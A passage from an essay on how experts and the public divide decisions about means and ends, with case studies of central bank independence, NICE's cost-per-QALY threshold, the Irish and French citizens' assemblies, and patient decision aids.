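The White House then set up a three-person committee, which included Trump's top economic adviser, to hear the allegations. In November, Cook declined to appear because she thought the committee had already made up its mind, according to *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (ABC News, 2026). Trump has been more patient with Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chair. In July, Trump said he wanted a rate cut but would defer to Warsh, according to *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike* (Halaschak, 2026).

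A president who thinks the Fed worries too much about inflation can ask Congress to change the Fed's goals. That would mean a public argument about how much inflation to accept in return for more jobs. The president could instead replace governors until the board votes for lower rates, which could have the same effect without the public argument.

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, using news reports to decide which were politically motivated. After a politically motivated change, interest rates fell and inflation rose, but the economy also grew faster for a time. If the new governor held unorthodox views, forecasters raised their long-term inflation forecasts by between half a percentage point and one point over two years, but did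 not expect faster long-term growth.

The short burst of growth explains the temptation, and an unemployed builder might reasonably welcome it, though the improvement wouldn't last. The study also found that long-term inflation forecasts were further above target in countries where political changes of governor were common, but it found no such relationship with a bank's legal independence. Central banks have been gaining legal independence. A survey by Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan, announced by IMFS (2026), cites 35 reforms since 2016 that increased it and only 7 that reduced it.

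### Rationing health care in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. When NICE recommends a medicine, the NHS normally has to make it available within three months.

NICE measures benefits in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. The fractions come from surveys of the public. If people think that ten years with a certain kind of pain are as good as six healthy years, a year with that pain counts as 0.6 QALYs. This is a clever way to consult people about ends, because they can answer without knowing anything about drugs.

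Suppose a new drug costs £26,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and gives each patient one more year of life, at a quality of 0.8. It costs

$$\frac{£26{,}000}{0.8} = £32{,}500 \text{ per QALY}$$

An independent committee then compares this figure with a threshold. The manufacturer supplies much of the evidence, but outside academics check it, and companies and patient groups can appeal against the decision.

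The figure leaves open whether a QALY should count for more if it goes to a child, or to someone who will otherwise die next month. In 2002, NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise on such questions. NICE chose the questions, and the members spent a few days discussing them and hearing from experts. They advised against giving people lower priority simply because they were old, and NICE broadly followed that advice. In 2006, most members also supported a "rule of rescue", which would make exceptions for identifiable people in immediate danger of death. NICE declined to adopt a separate rule, because spending more on these people would leave less for other patients.

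That was a reasonable argument, but it concerned ends, and the experts made the final decision. In 2008, NICE asked the Council's members when to make exceptions to the threshold, but others decided what the threshold should be. NICE later stopped convening the Council.

For a long time, the price NICE put on a year of healthy life came largely from precedents set by its technical committees, not from a decision by anyone outside NICE. According to the UK government, NICE had no explicit threshold when it opened in 1999. In 2004, it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which reflected what its committees had already been accepting.

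Ministers sometimes bypassed NICE. From 2010, the government paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, through what became the Cancer Drugs Fund. Ajay Aggarwal and his colleagues later found that the fund had spent £1.27 billion by 2016. Only 18 of the 47 drug uses they examined had good evidence of extending survival, typically by about three months.

In 2026, ministers took control of the threshold. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* sets out a new power to direct NICE on its core threshold, and removes NICE's duty to consult on resulting changes of method. In April, the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000, so the drug in the example now falls within it. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year. It already recommended 91% of those it evaluated, or about 70 a year, so the larger effect may be on prices. A company whose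 drug adds two QALYs could charge up to £10,000 more per patient and still fall within the range.

Elected ministers have a better claim than a technical committee to decide what the country should pay for health. But they announced this decision as part of an economic deal with the United States and their own industrial strategy (NICE, 2025), and didn't reach it by asking what patients needed. The United States wanted Britain to pay more for new medicines, and in return agreed to exempt British medicines from tariffs.

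Those may be good reasons, but other patients can lose out in ways that are hard to see. In 2015, Karl Claxton and other economists at the University of York estimated that the NHS gained an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing services. If that is still roughly right, paying £35,000 for one QALY means giving up more than two and a half QALYs elsewhere, unless the budget grows to cover it. The patient who gets the new drug knows she has benefited, but the people who wait longer for a scan or a mental health appointment don't know that a drug's price had anything to do with it, so they're unlikely to complain to NICE or their MP.

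The threshold also varies by disease. For very rare diseases, NICE can accept between £100,000 and £300,000 per QALY. Few voters could say who decided that a healthy year for a patient with a very rare disease can be worth several times as much as one for a patient with a common disease.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a *citizens' assembly*, people chosen by lot to resemble the population hear evidence on a question and recommend an answer. Its members have more time than voters to think about what they want, but they depend heavily on whoever chooses the experts and words the question.

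Ireland's best-known citizens' assembly met from 2016 to 2018. It had 99 citizens and a chair, the former Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. Parliament set the topics, starting with the constitutional ban on almost all abortions. A panel of academics and doctors helped Laffoy choose the speakers, who included specialists in law, medicine and ethics, and campaigners on both sides. The members also asked to hear from women who had faced a decision about abortion, and the organisers played recorded interviews with them. So the members had some control over the evidence, though the organisers chose most of it.

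After five weekends, 87% of those voting opposed keeping Ireland's ban as it stood, and 64% wanted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then considered the proposals, the government drafted a law, and in May 2018 the public voted by 66% to 34% to remove the ban.

The assembly probably affected politicians more than voters. Most Irish politicians had avoided the subject for years, and the assembly's result gave them a reason to act. But in an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they hadn't changed their minds in the previous five years. Irish voters also don't always follow such bodies' recommendations. An earlier convention, which included politicians, recommended both same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidents. In 2015, 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage, but 73% rejected the lower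 age.

Taking part in an assembly can change people's views. Irish researchers ran a weekend pilot in 2011, before the official assemblies, and surveyed both the participants and similar people who had stayed at home. The participants' opinions on taxes and spending shifted more than the others' did, and they became more willing to accept higher taxes. They may have come to understand what public services cost, or the speakers may have been persuasive. It is hard to tell which from the surveys, so it matters a lot who picks the speakers.

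France used an assembly differently. In 2019, President Macron's government asked 150 citizens how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The government had already chosen the end, or at least an intermediate aim, and wanted laypeople to propose the means. This reverses the old idea that people know their own ends and should trust experts for the means. A builder knows whether he could afford a higher fuel price, but not how many tonnes of carbon dioxide it would save.

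The members therefore needed a lot of help. They split into five groups, on subjects such as housing and transport, and each group worked with its own specialists. Lawyers turned their ideas into draft legislation. Laurence Tubiana, who co-chaired the organising committee, had helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement and ran a foundation that campaigns for climate policy. She knew the subject extremely well but also had a strong view about it. The members sometimes resisted. They voted down a 28-hour working week and avoided raising the carbon tax, which many economists favour but which had set off the "yellow vest" protests a year earlier.

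They produced 149 proposals. Macron had promised that these would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations, but he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h, which polls suggested most of the public also opposed. Parliament's 2021 climate law contained weaker versions of many of the others. When the members met to rate the government's response to their proposals, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

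The Irish members had an easier job. Medical evidence could inform their decision about abortion but not settle it, so their lack of expertise mattered less. When the same assembly turned to climate change in 2017, 80% of the members said they would pay higher taxes on activities that cause a lot of emissions. That kind of answer is very useful to a government, because it shows what people will accept once they know the reasons. Ireland later legislated to raise its carbon tax every year until 2030, though it has not adopted the tax on farm emissions that the members also recommended.

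### Patient decision aids

The smallest of the four arrangements could help the hiker directly. A *patient decision aid* is a booklet, video or website for someone facing a medical choice. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) explains that an aid should at least make clear that a decision is needed, give evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and help the patient work out how much those benefits and harms matter to her.

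A decision aid for her knee might show 100 little figures for each treatment. For the operation, 20 of them would represent people left in lasting pain, though her surgeon had told her 5. The aid would also include questions about how much she would mind being able to walk but not hike, and how much she would mind the pain. She sets the end, researchers supply the evidence about means, and she and the surgeon decide together.

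The Cochrane review covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. On average, a decision aid raised people's scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the number who had an accurate idea of the risks. People were also about 75% more likely to make a choice that was both well informed and in line with their values. If 40 out of 100 patients would do so with ordinary care, about 70 would with an aid. Jenkins notes in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that appointments didn't become much longer.

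The results on knowledge are the most convincing, because a test can show whether a patient knows that 20 people in 100 end up in pain. To judge whether she has chosen in line with her values, researchers usually ask what matters to her and compare her answers with the treatment she picks. Like the studies of relatives and doctors, this method has the weakness of taking her answers as the truth. An aid with no question about lasting pain could score well and still lead her to the wrong treatment, like the shopping assistant that asked about comfort but not sound. The review also found that people who used aids regretted their decisions about as much as people who didn't.

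Decision aids may affect how many people have surgery. When Group Health, a health insurer in Washington State that ran its own clinics, began giving them to patients with bad hips and knees, knee replacements fell by 38% within six months. The researchers compared patients before and after the change rather than assigning them at random, so something else may have contributed. Group Health also saved money when patients didn't have surgery. That doesn't make its aids misleading, but someone else should check what they contain. Washington State has certified decision aids since 2016 and asks about their authors' conflicts of interest.

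Even a good decision aid helps only if doctors use it. Since 2015, America's Medicare scheme has required doctors to use one before ordering a scan to screen for lung cancer. In 14 recorded conversations about screening, doctors spent an average of about a minute on the subject, and there was no sign that any of them had used an aid. Fourteen conversations are too few to show what most doctors do, but they suggest that the rule is easy to ignore.

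### Does a measurable end help?

| | Who sets the end | Who finds the means | Who checks the advisers | Where the division breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | The government, with a 2% target | A committee of nine | The chancellor, Parliament and monthly inflation figures | The Bank chooses how fast to reach the target, and who gains or loses on the way |
| NICE | Surveys for the value of health; NICE and now ministers for the price | Technical committees | Outside academics and appeals | The patients who lose can't tell that they have lost |
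| Irish assembly on abortion | Citizens, then all voters | Parliament and its lawyers | The chair, an expert panel and rival campaigners | The organisers choose most of the speakers |
| French climate convention | The government | Citizens, with specialists' help | An organising committee | Laypeople had to find the means, and politicians could ignore them |
| Decision aids | The patient | Researchers and her doctor | Trials, and certification in some places | The aid may leave out what she cares about, or nobody may use it |

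A measurable end helps most when experts make the final decision. Anyone can look up last month's inflation, so the Bank can't hide a miss for long. But the inflation figure measures only part of what people want from a central bank. Inflation was fairly close to target in much of the rich world in 2007, shortly before the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Wachtel and Blejer (2020) describe how badly the crisis damaged the reputation of independent central bankers, whom the public blamed for far more than inflation.

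NICE's threshold is also a number, but it works less well as a check because the people who lose care to fund new drugs can't see that loss. If the government published an estimate of the care that each expensive new drug displaces, voters could at least argue about it. Ministers would probably also find it harder to raise the threshold as part of a trade deal.

The Irish vote and the decision aids don't depend on a measurable end. No one can measure whether Ireland chose the right abortion law, and the hiker will never know how her knee would have done with the other treatment. But in both cases, the people whose ends were at stake heard the evidence and then decided for themselves. They needed honest experts for a few weekends or a single appointment, whereas a country that lets a committee set interest rates has to keep checking the committee for as long as the arrangement lasts.
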